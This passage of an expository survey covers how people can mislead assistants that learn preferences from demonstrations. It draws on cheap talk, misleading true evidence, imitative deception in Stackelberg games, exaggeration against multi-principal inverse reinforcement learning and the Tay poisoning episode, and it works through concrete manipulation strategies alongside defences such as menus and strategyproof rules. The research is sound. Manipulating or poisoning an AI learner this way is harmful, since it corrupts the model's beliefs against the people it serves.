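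So far, the neighbour has lost nothing by lying. Suppose the grass is a shortcut worth 1.1 points to anyone who may use it. The neighbour now loses 1.1 points with each misleading walk, which might put them off, but each walk is also more convincing because the literal assistant takes the shortcut into account. With β = 1, it expects a person who may use the grass to do so three times in four, so a single walk on the pavement lowers its belief to 1/5, and the neighbour needs one walk instead of two.

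An owner can use the same inference to get around a limit. Suppose the lawn belongs to a landlord, and the owner gains 3 from every crossing, allowed or not. Crossing without permission causes the landlord a loss of 4, which the assistant has instructions to count, so it still values such a crossing at −1. It initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the grass being allowed, so it stays off. If the owner steps on the grass once, either assistant becomes convinced that the grass is allowed, and the owner then gains 3 on every trip.

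### What a biased person can still communicate

The neighbour and the owner have no shared interest in the grass. Most conflicts are milder, and a person with a small conflict of interest still has some reason to tell the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a person will reveal. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message takes no money or effort and commits nobody to anything.

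Suppose an assistant makes coffee for its owner, whose preferred sweetness, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 each day. A housemate who shares the pot knows θ and reports it to the assistant, but wants the coffee 0.1 sweeter than the owner does. Each person loses the square of the difference between the sweetness they want and the sweetness they get. The assistant tries to minimize only the owner's loss, and it knows how the housemate's taste differs from the owner's.

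An exact and honest report can't last. If the assistant believed it, the housemate would add 0.1. If the assistant then subtracted 0.1, the housemate would add more. What can last is a vaguer report. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

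With a bias of 0.1, the housemate can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the assistant answers with the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the housemate wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two answers, so either report is equally good. The housemate prefers 0.15 when θ is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so the report is truthful. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the dividing point for two intervals as (1 − 4 × bias)/2, which reaches zero when the bias is 1/4. At that bias or higher, the housemate can communicate nothing, and the assistant makes every cup at 0.5.

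| Housemate's bias | Most informative report | Share of the assistant's average squared error that the report removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact value | 100% |
| 0.05 | three intervals, divided at 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | two intervals, divided at 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | two intervals, divided at 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | nothing | 0% |

The receiver in this model knows the sender's bias and allows for it, so nobody is fooled. But their conflict still reduces the information the receiver gets. This hurts the sender too, who would be better off if they could commit to telling the truth.

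A standard assistant doesn't know that its demonstrator is biased. If it takes the housemate's reports at face value, the housemate adds 0.1 to each one and the coffee is nearly always 0.1 too sweet for the owner. The average squared error is then about 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the assistant that knows about the bias and 0.083 for one that ignores the housemate. The owner is better off with the assistant that believes the housemate, because a constant exaggeration preserves nearly all the information in the report, while general suspicion destroys much of it. Believing the housemate becomes worse than ignoring them only when the bias passes about 1/3.

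This comparison favours trust because the housemate mostly wants what the owner wants. It doesn't apply to the neighbour, who wants the assistant on the pavement whether or not the grass is allowed. An assistant that knew this would learn nothing from the neighbour's walks, so it would keep its belief that the grass is allowed at 1/2 and would cross the grass.

Random errors in the message can improve communication. Blume and colleagues consider a sender with a bias of 0.1 and replace one message in 126 with a random one. The receiver can't tell which messages are genuine, so it responds to a low report with a slightly higher action than it otherwise would. This action is closer to what the sender wanted, which makes finer reports possible, and the average squared error can fall from 37/1200 to 36/1200. The gain is small at this bias, but at biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where error-free messages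 convey nothing, even a little noise makes some communication possible.

People in laboratory experiments reveal more than the model predicts. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) gave one player in each pair, the sender, a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The other player, the receiver, earned most by choosing an action equal to the number, while the sender earned most if the action was higher than the number by a fixed amount, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 in different treatments. As that amount grew, messages carried less information, as the theory predicts. At 4, they still carried some information, although the theory predicts none. When senders reported a 5, the true number averaged 3.25. It was 1 in 44 per cent of cases, consistent with senders simply naming the action they wanted, and 5 in 29 per cent. Some senders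 always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. The players showed no clear sign of learning to do otherwise over 31 rounds in one session.

These receivers were people. A sender who tells an inconvenient truth to a stranger may be less scrupulous with a machine.

### Whether people take the gain

The closest experiments on how people treat machines use social dilemmas, games in which cooperation benefits both players but exposes each to a selfish partner. No one in these games teaches a goal, and a player can exploit a partner by picking the more profitable option, without having to predict what the partner will infer. The experiments therefore measure people's willingness to profit at a machine's expense, but not whether they could work out how to mislead a machine that learns from them.

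In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with five games. They told participants whether their partner was an anonymous person or an AI system, and paid participants for the points they earned. In the Trust game, for example, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player could give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

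| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 43% | 22% |

All the differences except the one in Stag Hunt were statistically significant. Distrust doesn't explain them, because participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. Among second players in the Trust game, 79 per cent expected a human partner to cooperate and 83 per cent expected the AI to.

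A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain the exploitation either. Stag Hunt was included to test this. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating. Most participants still cooperated with the AI there, and they exploited it in games where doing so earned them more.

Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game so that the partner's cooperation would be clearly kind. By the last move, the partner had taken a risk with nothing extra to gain, and the participant could split four stars evenly or keep them all. Most people kept them all, and those who did felt significantly less guilty when the partner was an AI.

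In repeat experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game, though they cooperated more in Chicken than before. But no identifiable person lost money, whereas the neighbour who keeps an assistant off the grass harms a particular owner, which might restrain some people. The participants were also all workers on a single online platform, and *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people's readiness to exploit machines differs between cultures.

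Later experiments found smaller gaps or none. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as humans or bots. Participants cooperated with humans 52 per cent of the time and with bots 49 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their motives for defecting differed more. Bazazi and colleagues asked participants what they expected their partner to do, and counted a defection as exploitation if the participant expected the partner to cooperate. Exploitation made up 29.5 per cent of defections against humans and 40.6 per cent against bots.

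Participants exploited their partners in about 14 per cent of all decisions with humans and 21 per cent with bots. Overall cooperation rates differed much less because participants defected out of distrust slightly less often with bots. For an assistant that learns from people, the exploitation figure matters more than the cooperation rate. Exploitation also varied with the partner's gender label. Across humans and bots together, it accounted for 49 per cent of defections against partners labelled female and 18 per cent of those against partners labelled male.

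*The art of compensation*, a study of mixed teams of people and machines, describes an earlier experiment in which participants could earn more by being dishonest. They cheated machines more than they cheated people, and preferred to play with machines for that reason.

The evidence from repeated games is more favourable. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, and in 84 per cent when they could chat once before the game began. When players could chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although the gap was only marginally significant and faded in later games. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't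 show whether people who can't chat cooperate less with a machine than with another person. When cooperation broke down, the human almost always defected first.

Exploiting a cooperative partner was a poor strategy in that game. Two cooperators earned 30 points each per round, two defectors earned 17 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so a player could expect four more. A defector would gain 7 points at once but, if the partner retaliated until the end, would lose 13 in each later round, or 52 on average. GPT-5.2 retaliated for longer than people did, but an assistant that only updates its beliefs about θ doesn't retaliate at all.

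Repetition alone may not be enough to get people to cooperate with a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, until the partners learned they were playing with bots. That game differs from the one with GPT-5.2 in several ways, so the chat isn't the only possible reason their results differ.

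In larger groups, the label made no detectable difference. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with one bot, which they labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of 100 tokens to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Any effect of the AI label on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens. However, players saw only the group's total, and holding back tokens reduced the payouts to the two other people as well as to the bot. Someone teaching a household assistant deals with the machine directly, as participants in the two-player games did.

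## Misleading with true evidence

The neighbour who keeps to the pavement misleads the assistant without giving it any false evidence. People who are allowed on the grass often take the pavement too, and the assistant's only error is what it infers from that choice. Psychologists have studied the same kind of deception between people, using games in which an informant may not lie but can choose which true facts to reveal.

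*A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who comes home from a weekend in Las Vegas, where he won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games. His wife asks whether he gambled, and he truthfully says that he won $2,000 playing poker. She will probably conclude that he came home richer, because she expects an honest answer to include any large losses. If she thought he was mentioning facts at random, she would infer much less from his answer.

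### The informant's choice and the learner's reading

In the recursion behind the pedagogic assistant, a teacher with helpfulness exponent α reasons about a literal learner. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, use the same two rules but let the informant and the learner reason about each other. Let I be the probability that an informant who knows the true hypothesis *h* picks the example *d*, L the learner's belief after seeing it, and P the learner's belief beforehand. Then:

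I(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) ∝ I(d | h) × P(h)

The informant may use only true examples, so *I* is zero for any example that contradicts *h*. The equations for the informant's choices and the learner's beliefs each depend on the other's result. Shafto and colleagues therefore start with an informant who picks true examples at random, calculate what the learner would believe, use that belief to recalculate the informant's choices, and repeat until the results stop changing.

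They considered only values of α of zero or more. Ransom and colleagues also use negative values, which describe an informant who wants to hide the truth. Suppose informants can choose among three true examples, which would leave the learner assigning the truth a probability of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The table shows how often each informant picks each example.

| Learner's belief in the truth afterwards | Helpful (α = 1) | Random (α = 0) | Deceptive (α = −1) |
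|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 33% | 57% |

An informant with a very large negative α always picks the last example. Deception works when the learner assumes the wrong exponent, interpreting the example as if α were 1 when the informant chose it with a negative α.

### A rectangle drawn too small

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with the rectangle game. The informant can see a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it, and the learner then has to draw the rectangle. A learner who assumes only that the marks are accurate needs six well-placed points to be certain of the answer. If the learner also expects help, two points are enough, because a helpful informant marks opposite corners and the learner can draw the tightest rectangle that contains them.

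This shortcut can fail on a board with three squares in a row. Suppose the rectangle covers the left two squares, the right two or all three, and the learner thinks these are equally likely. The informant has to mark two squares inside the rectangle. If it covers all three, a helpful informant would mark the two ends, because only the three-square rectangle contains both. A deceptive informant would mark the left and middle squares instead.

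Those marks rule out the rectangle on the right. If the informant picks squares at random, the short rectangle on the left always produces these marks, and the long one produces them one time in three. The learner's belief in the long rectangle is therefore

(1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4

Now suppose the learner expects a helpful informant with α = 1. When the rectangle is long, marking the ends would give the learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and either of the other pairs would give 1/4. The informant therefore marks the ends two times in three and each other pair one time in six. The learner who expects this sees the left and middle marks and gives the long rectangle a probability of only

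(1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 1/7

Repeating the same reasoning lowers the belief to 1/10, then to 1/13, and it approaches zero with further rounds. The learner becomes certain of the tightest rectangle, which is wrong even though both marks are true.

| How the learner interprets the left and middle marks | Belief in the long rectangle |
|---|---|
| Only as ruling out rectangles that don't fit | 0.50 |
| As a random choice of true marks | 0.25 |
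| As a helpful choice, after one round of reasoning | 0.14 |
| As a helpful choice, after endless rounds | 0 |
| As a deceptive choice (α = −1) aimed at a learner whose belief would be 0.14 | 0.32 |

Suspicion helps the learner but isn't enough to identify the true rectangle, because an informant with the short rectangle would have to mark the same pair. The marks are therefore still good evidence for the short rectangle.

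People do interpret examples this way. In the full rectangle game, students who were teaching put most of their inside points in the corners. Students who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not.

In a second experiment, Shafto and colleagues separated the effect of the examples from the effect of what people were told about them. They showed 84 people three lines of different lengths and asked which other lines belonged to the same category. Some people saw lines that a teacher had chosen, and others saw a random sample. Within each group, the researchers described the lines either as a teacher's choice or as random. People who were told that a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, and those who believed this about random lines accepted the narrowest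 range. They had treated the limits of a chance sample as the limits of the category, although nobody had tried to mislead them about the category.

### What people reveal when they want to hide something

Ransom and colleagues first asked 96 psychology students, who had nothing at stake, to imagine seven situations like the one with the gambler, each with a reason to deceive. Students chose among two lies, two misleading truths, two uninformative remarks and the full truth. They chose a misleading truth in 37 per cent of their answers, the full truth in another 37 per cent, an uninformative remark in 15 per cent and a lie in 10 per cent. Random answers would have produced 29 per cent for each kind of deception and 14 per cent for the full truth, so the students chose the full truth much more often than chance and misleading truths only modestly more often.

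The main experiments used a treasure hunt. A pirate and an explorer see the same four maps, each with a different shaded area, and only the pirate knows which map is genuine. The pirate has to give the explorer a hint, which marks a few places where treasure really lies. Participants played the pirate, tried to keep the genuine map secret, and had three hints to choose from:

- a helpful hint, which fitted only the genuine map;
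- an uninformative hint, which fitted all four maps and pointed to none;
- a misleading hint, which traced the shape of a false map but also fitted the genuine one.

The misleading hint sometimes ruled out one or two of the other false maps. In the first experiment, 120 students each made 30 choices. The more maps the misleading hint ruled out, the less often they used it, and overall they used the uninformative hint most. This was sensible, because ruling out false maps can help the explorer. If the explorer takes the hint only as a fact, an uninformative hint leaves a one in four chance of choosing the genuine map, while a misleading hint that rules out two maps raises that chance to one in two.

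Ransom and colleagues also expected pirates to mislead less when the explorer had reason to be suspicious. They told participants that the hint came from a random member of a crew of six, that between one and five of them were deceivers, and that the explorer knew how many. This made no detectable difference to which hints people chose.

The second experiment told participants directly what the explorer believed. The researchers recruited 98 people online and excluded 22 who didn't seem to understand the task, which left 76. This time suspicion mattered, and participants misled much more often when the explorer expected a hint from a teammate than from an opponent, although the uninformative hint was still the most popular overall. The original test treated every choice as independent, even though each person made many. Ransom's doctoral thesis, *What lies behind the data?* (2019), reanalysed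 the data to allow for differences between individuals and found the same effect. The ratio of misleading to uninformative hints was about three times as high when the explorer was trusting.

### Why mislead instead of saying nothing useful

The thesis adds an experiment with 98 people in the explorer's role. When they believed a teammate had sent the true but misleading hint, most picked the false map it resembled. When they believed an opponent had sent it, they seemed to guess among the maps it didn't rule out.

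The simple α model doesn't predict misleading hints, even though they seem the obvious strategy against a trusting explorer. Ransom found that in this model an uninformative hint always hides the truth better. A trusting explorer favours maps with small shaded areas, whatever the marks look like, because each true mark is more likely to come from a small area than from a large one. The genuine map had a larger shaded area than the false one that the hint imitated, so even scattered marks made it seem less likely. The misleading hint added little to this effect and could rule out other wrong answers.

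To explain why people mislead, Ransom had to add the assumption that explorers rely more on a hint that looks carefully chosen. Marks that trace a map look deliberate, unlike scattered marks. With this assumption, the model matched the behavior of the pirates who misled trusting explorers but stopped misleading them when they were suspicious. Ransom describes the evidence that explorers reason this way as modest.

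Players in each role also fell into two groups, which the averages don't show. Of the 76 pirates, 32 misled trusting explorers at least half the time, and the other 44 mostly gave uninformative hints whatever the explorer believed. Of the 98 explorers, 58 fell for the misleading hint nearly every time they trusted its sender, and 40 were more cautious. Ransom chose these groups after looking at the data, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.

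### When lying is allowed

The pirates faced imaginary explorers, but *To catch a liar* (Montague, Navarro and colleagues, 2011) used real pairs of students, who sat on opposite sides of a screen and played the rectangle game by computer. The rectangle was a plot where a gang had buried money. For each of 20 plots, the learner had five chances to either ask the informant for a hint or dig at a chosen point and see what was there. Half the informants scored points when the learner drew an accurate rectangle, and the other half when the learner drew an inaccurate one. After exclusions, 26 pairs remained in each group.

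Here informants could lie, and many did. Those who wanted the learner to fail lied in 41 per cent of their hints, compared with 7 per cent for helpful informants. Another 31 per cent of their hints were true but evasive, marking places well outside the rectangle as empty, compared with 10 per cent for helpful informants. Helpful informants gave far more points inside the rectangle, especially near its corners.

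Montague and colleagues write that deceptive informants misled more often than they lied. That holds only if all their true hints count as misleading, but some were useful because they marked corners or edges. Learners who received more lies drew worse rectangles. The link between evasive hints and error was weaker and not statistically significant, though with 52 pairs the study could easily have missed a small effect.

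A true but badly chosen hint has its full effect only on someone who expects help, which may explain why the evasive hints did so little. The researchers had warned the learners that the informant might be deceptive, and the learners later rated the two kinds of informant differently.

Lying was much more common in this game than in the imagined situations, where it made up 10 per cent of answers. Those situations involved a spouse or someone else the student would see again, whereas informants in the game had to deceive a stranger. The pairs also played many rounds, and a learner could expose a lie, but not an evasion, by digging at the marked spot.

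### From hints to demonstrations

A pedagogic assistant uses the learner's equation with a positive α, so the calculation for the three squares also applies to it. Suppose a household shares all three fridge shelves, but one flatmate would like to keep the bottom one private. The flatmate takes food from the top and middle shelves while an assistant watches to learn which shelves are shared. If the assistant starts with the same three possibilities as the learner, it gives "all shared" a probability of 1/4 if it reads the choices literally, and 1/7 or less if it reads them pedagogically. As with the neighbour, the literal reading only delays the error. If the assistant sees the flatmate choose the same two shelves again, the probability under the literal reading falls to 1/10.

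Demonstrators aren't bound by the rule against lying, so they can act in ways that are inconsistent with the truth. The neighbour's walk on the pavement resembles a true but misleading hint. A trespasser who crosses forbidden grass to convince the assistant that it is allowed is doing something closer to lying. Experiments without lies therefore understate what a demonstrator can do, although a false demonstration may have drawbacks for the demonstrator, as trespassing does.

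A negative α also describes many deceivers poorly. It represents a wish to keep the learner from the truth, whatever the learner believes instead, and an uninformative hint may be enough for that. The neighbour needs the assistant to believe specifically that the grass is forbidden. Ransom and colleagues mention that a model could give the informant and the learner separate payoffs, but they chose α because it is simpler. Separate payoffs fit the neighbour better, and would give people like the neighbour more reason to mislead than the pirates had.

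These experiments show that people can predict another person's inference well enough to exploit it, at least when they are asked to and the choice is simple. The pirates picked from three ready-made hints and imagined a human explorer. A person trying to mislead an assistant has to invent the action and guess how a machine will interpret it, which may be harder. But someone who lives with an assistant can watch what it does and try again, while Montague's informants couldn't see their scores during the game.

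The pirates changed their hints in response to the explorer's suspicion when the researchers told them what the explorer believed, but not when they had to work it out from the make-up of the crew. An assistant that becomes more suspicious without showing it may therefore do little to discourage people from trying to mislead it. If it makes its suspicion obvious, they may switch to uninformative behaviour, which protects it from some false conclusions but teaches it very little.

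## Pretending to have other preferences

A person can deceive an assistant by always acting as someone with different preferences would. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this imitative deception in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. For example, a neighbour who never steps on the grass behaves exactly like someone who isn't allowed on it. The assistant can't detect the deception by looking for odd behaviour, because under its model of humans, each of these actions is what a person with some goal would do. It therefore makes the choice that would be best for someone with the imitated preferences.

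Gan and colleagues expect imitation to be the most common form of deception in practice because it is so simple. The deceiver chooses whom to imitate and keeps it up, without having to invent a misleading action for each occasion.

### A ranger and a poacher

Imitation is easiest to study in a Stackelberg game, which has two players. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds. The strategy can involve chance, such as patrolling one area three days in four. An assistant is in the leader's position when it learns about someone whose interests differ from its principal's and then settles on a way of dealing with them. (If the two shared a payoff, imitation would gain the follower nothing, like any other lie.)

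In Gan and colleagues' example, a ranger protects two areas but can patrol only one at a time, and a poacher attacks one of them. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B. The ranger thinks the two types are equally likely.

| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
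| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Type A gains a lot from an unguarded area 1, so the ranger's best strategy against type A is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Type A then expects 0 from attacking either area. If they attack area 1, the ranger expects 1/2. Type A would strictly prefer to attack area 1 if the ranger patrolled it very slightly less. Against type B, the best strategy is to patrol each area half the time, and both players expect 0.

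The ranger can find out the type with a test. If the ranger patrols area 1 three days in five, an honest type A attacks area 1 and an honest type B attacks area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B therefore attacks area 2 during the test. This costs them 0.8 per round, because they expect −0.2 from area 2 and 0.6 from area 1. But the ranger then switches to patrolling each area half the time, and the poacher attacks area 1 and expects

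1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1

per round instead of 0. One round under the new patrol more than pays for one round of pretending. The ranger's payoff falls from 1/2 to 0.

Type B has no reason to imitate type A, because it would then have to attack area 1 under the heavier patrol, for an expected payoff of −1/2.

### What the leader can do about it

The ranger can remove the temptation to pretend, with almost no loss, by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time when the poacher seems to be type B. A real type B then prefers area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff against them from 0 to about −0.005. A type A poacher who pretends to be type B must also attack area 2 and now expects −1/3 instead of 1, so they do better by being honest. Averaged over the two types, the ranger expects 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers were honest anyway and 0 if the ranger trusts deceitful ones.

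Gan and colleagues generalize this to a menu, which lists in advance how the leader will treat each type of follower. They prove that there is always a menu under which no type gains by imitating another and the leader does at least as well as with the best single strategy for everyone.

The remedy works only if the poacher has to keep acting like type B after the ranger has chosen a patrol. A poacher who can stop pretending then will attack area 1 and expect about 1 again. Gan and colleagues leave this case to future work. The case matters for any assistant that learns for a while and then stops, because the person can then change their behaviour.

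Finding the best menu is also hard. A leader who designs the menu around a single type can guarantee 1/n of the best possible payoff, where n is the number of types. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than this in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes manageable if there are few types, or if the leader may choose at random among several entries for each type and requires that honesty be everyone's best choice.

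The effect of deception on a trusting leader varies greatly between games. In one game, a leader who learns the follower's type and acts on it ends up with a payoff arbitrarily close to zero, while a leader who ignores the type gets 0.5. In another, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower who pretends to value mutual cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and both do better than if they had both defected.

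In simulated games with random payoffs, a leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower usually did nearly as well as with an honest one. Gan and colleagues suggest that much of the harm was offset by cases where the follower's imitation of another type didn't hurt the leader or even helped. The leader's losses were largest when the players' interests were about half opposed, and they grew with the number of follower types. A real deceiver may choose when to deceive, so the average over random games is a poor guide to how much the leader could lose.

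### Inventing a set of preferences

The poacher can imitate only one other type, but in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the follower can pretend to have any payoffs.

One of their examples can be read as a bargain over price. A purchasing assistant, the leader, either demands a discount or pays the list price. A supplier, the follower, sells either to the assistant or to another buyer. The supplier knows how often the assistant demands discounts but must decide before learning whether it will demand one this time. The assistant gets 1 for a discounted purchase and 0 otherwise. The supplier gets 1 for a sale at the list price, 0 for a discounted sale, and some amount *c* for a sale to the other buyer.

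If *c* is 0.1, the assistant should demand a discount 90 per cent of the time. The supplier then expects 0.1 from either buyer and sells to the assistant, which expects 0.9. But if the supplier behaves as if the other buyer would pay 0.99, and refuses to sell whenever the assistant demands discounts more than 1 per cent of the time, the assistant learns to demand them only 1 per cent of the time. The supplier's payoff rises to 0.99 and the assistant's falls to 0.01.

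Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the bargain this value is 0, because the supplier can always sell elsewhere. The follower can also compute the best false payoffs efficiently. Those payoffs may leave the leader indifferent between several strategies. Unless the leader's own payoffs contain certain exact ties, however, a small adjustment makes the follower's preferred outcome the leader's only best choice, and the follower loses almost nothing by making it.

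Checking whether a follower's responses fit a consistent set of preferences would not protect the leader from deception. The check might expose a follower who makes arbitrary threats, but Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can achieve the same results by imitating someone with ordinary, consistent preferences.

The follower must know the leader's payoffs to do this calculation, and a person dealing with a household assistant may know the assistant's payoffs only roughly. Birmpas and colleagues list countermeasures and exact limits on the leader's loss as open problems.

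### One assistant, several principals

The poacher and the supplier are outsiders, but an assistant's own principals can also have reason to pretend. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) extends the assistance game to a single assistant that serves several people. Each person knows only their own reward function. The assistant tries to maximize the total reward, but each person would rather it maximized their own.

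Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat. An assistant watches the temperature each of them sets when alone, and uses the average when both are at home. One likes 18 degrees and the other likes 22, so if both are honest, the assistant sets 20. If the second flatmate sets 26 when alone, the average becomes 22, which is the temperature that flatmate wants.

In general, a person can work out what to demonstrate by multiplying their own ideal by the number of people and subtracting everyone else's demonstrations, which here gives 2 × 22 − 18 = 26. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that this works against maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that uses a version of the Boltzmann model. When this method pools several people's demonstrations, it fits a reward function under which the expected behaviour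 matches their average. A person can therefore pull the result towards their own ideal by acting as if they liked or disliked something more than they do. They can compute the best exaggeration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent this deception.

This strategy requires knowing what the others will demonstrate, and they can exaggerate too. If the thermostat runs from 15 to 30 degrees, the first flatmate will respond by setting 15 and the second by setting 29. The average is again 22, and the first flatmate can't go any lower, so the outcome depends on who has more room to exaggerate.

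In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested such an attack in a simulated grid of 5 by 6 squares with three kinds of feature. The second of two people valued the first two features almost equally and the third not at all. A program searched for the route that would serve this person best, counting both the route itself and what the assistant would do after learning from both people. The honest route was best when the first person cared only about the first feature, but the program found a dishonest route that did better when the first person cared only about the third. Whether honesty serves the second person best can therefore depend on the first person's preferences.

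Exaggeration also happens outside simulations. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the messages people sent it on Twitter. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They gave up almost nothing by sending extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues attribute Tay's behavior partly to the large number of messages and partly to their extremity, which they compare to exaggeration in the grid.

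### Why a cleverer rule doesn't solve it

Averaging is easy to exploit, but Gibbard's theorem, a voting result from the 1970s, shows that the problem is much more general. Suppose a rule uses people's choices, and no chance, to select one of at least three possible outcomes, and people may have any preferences over those outcomes. If each person always has a choice that is best for them whatever the others do, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one person decides alone. In 1978 Allan Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance. If each person always has a best choice under such a rule, it must be a lottery over rules that each either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes.

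Demonstrations count as votes in this theorem. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that when people care little about the demonstrations themselves, no other way of learning from those demonstrations removes people's incentive to misrepresent their preferences.

People can sometimes get a better result by pretending to have other preferences. For example, three flatmates might each show the assistant one dish, and it cooks the dish with the most votes, choosing at random if there is a tie. One flatmate shows it soup and another a sandwich. The third values salad at 0.5, soup at 0.4 and a sandwich at 0.1. Voting honestly for salad produces a three-way tie, with an expected value of (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.33. Pretending to prefer soup makes soup the winner, which is worth 0.4.

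The theorem doesn't apply if people's preferences have a simple enough shape. Suppose a third person who likes 20 degrees moves in with the flatmates who share the thermostat, and all three like a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. The assistant can use the median setting, which is 20. The person who likes 22 can set the thermostat to 30, but the median will still be 20. Setting it below 20 would move the median further from 22. Economists call a rule like this strategyproof, because nobody gains by misrepresenting their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences over whole tasks are usually so simple.

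### When a false demonstration costs something

Gibbard's theorem treats a vote as free, but showing the assistant soup may mean eating soup. Let the demonstration weight *d* say how much a person cares about their own demonstration compared with what the assistant does later. The person then tries to maximize

*d* × reward from the demonstration + reward from the assistant's action

In the vote over dishes, the third flatmate gets 0.5*d* + 0.33 by being honest and 0.4*d* + 0.4 by pretending. They get a higher total by pretending if *d* is 0, but by being honest if *d* is 1 (0.83 compared with 0.80).

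Fickinger and colleagues asked how often lying can benefit a person in this kind of vote, treating every way of dividing one point among the three dishes as equally likely. When *d* is 0, a person can sometimes gain by lying if their second favourite is worth more than 1/3, which is true for one third of possible preferences. When *d* is 1, the share falls to one ninth. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6*d*) for any *d*, which shrinks as *d* grows but never reaches zero. The people who still lie are those who like their two favourites almost equally, because they lose almost nothing by lying.

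If preferences can't be that close, a large enough *d* removes any reason to lie. Suppose every outcome is worth a whole number of points between 0 and M. A false demonstration then loses the person at least *d* points and gains them at most M, so when *d* is greater than M, lying always leaves them worse off, whatever rule the assistant uses. In a task with many steps, M has to cover the total a person could gain from everything the assistant does, so *d* may have to be very large.

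The July paper gives weight to people's own choices by having them choose repeatedly. Its setting is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with different rewards. Each person controls the assistant for T rounds and receives the reward of whatever they choose. The assistant records each person's most frequent choice as their vote, and then acts once.

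To change their recorded vote, a person has to make a false choice in at least half of their T rounds. The flatmate who values the dishes at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 loses at least 0.1 with each false choice, so lying loses them at least 0.05 × T in total. They can gain at most 0.5 from the lie, so beyond about ten rounds they lose more than they gain.

The calculation changes if the assistant acts more than once. If it will cook a hundred dinners based on what it learned, the possible gain is a hundred times as large, and each person would have to demonstrate for about a thousand rounds. People usually train an assistant to do much more work than they put into training it, and in those cases *d* is small.

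Even honest demonstrations may not tell the assistant enough. Suppose two people value dish X at 0.51 and dish Y at 0.49, and a third values Y at 1 and X at 0. If everyone honestly shows their favourite, X wins, although Y is worth 1.98 in total and X only 1.02. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a rule under which the assistant usually refuses to carry out a choice that the same person has made before, which gives people a reason to reveal their second and third choices. The rule guarantees a share of the highest possible total value, and that share shrinks slowly as the number of options grows.

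### Annotators who want to steer a model

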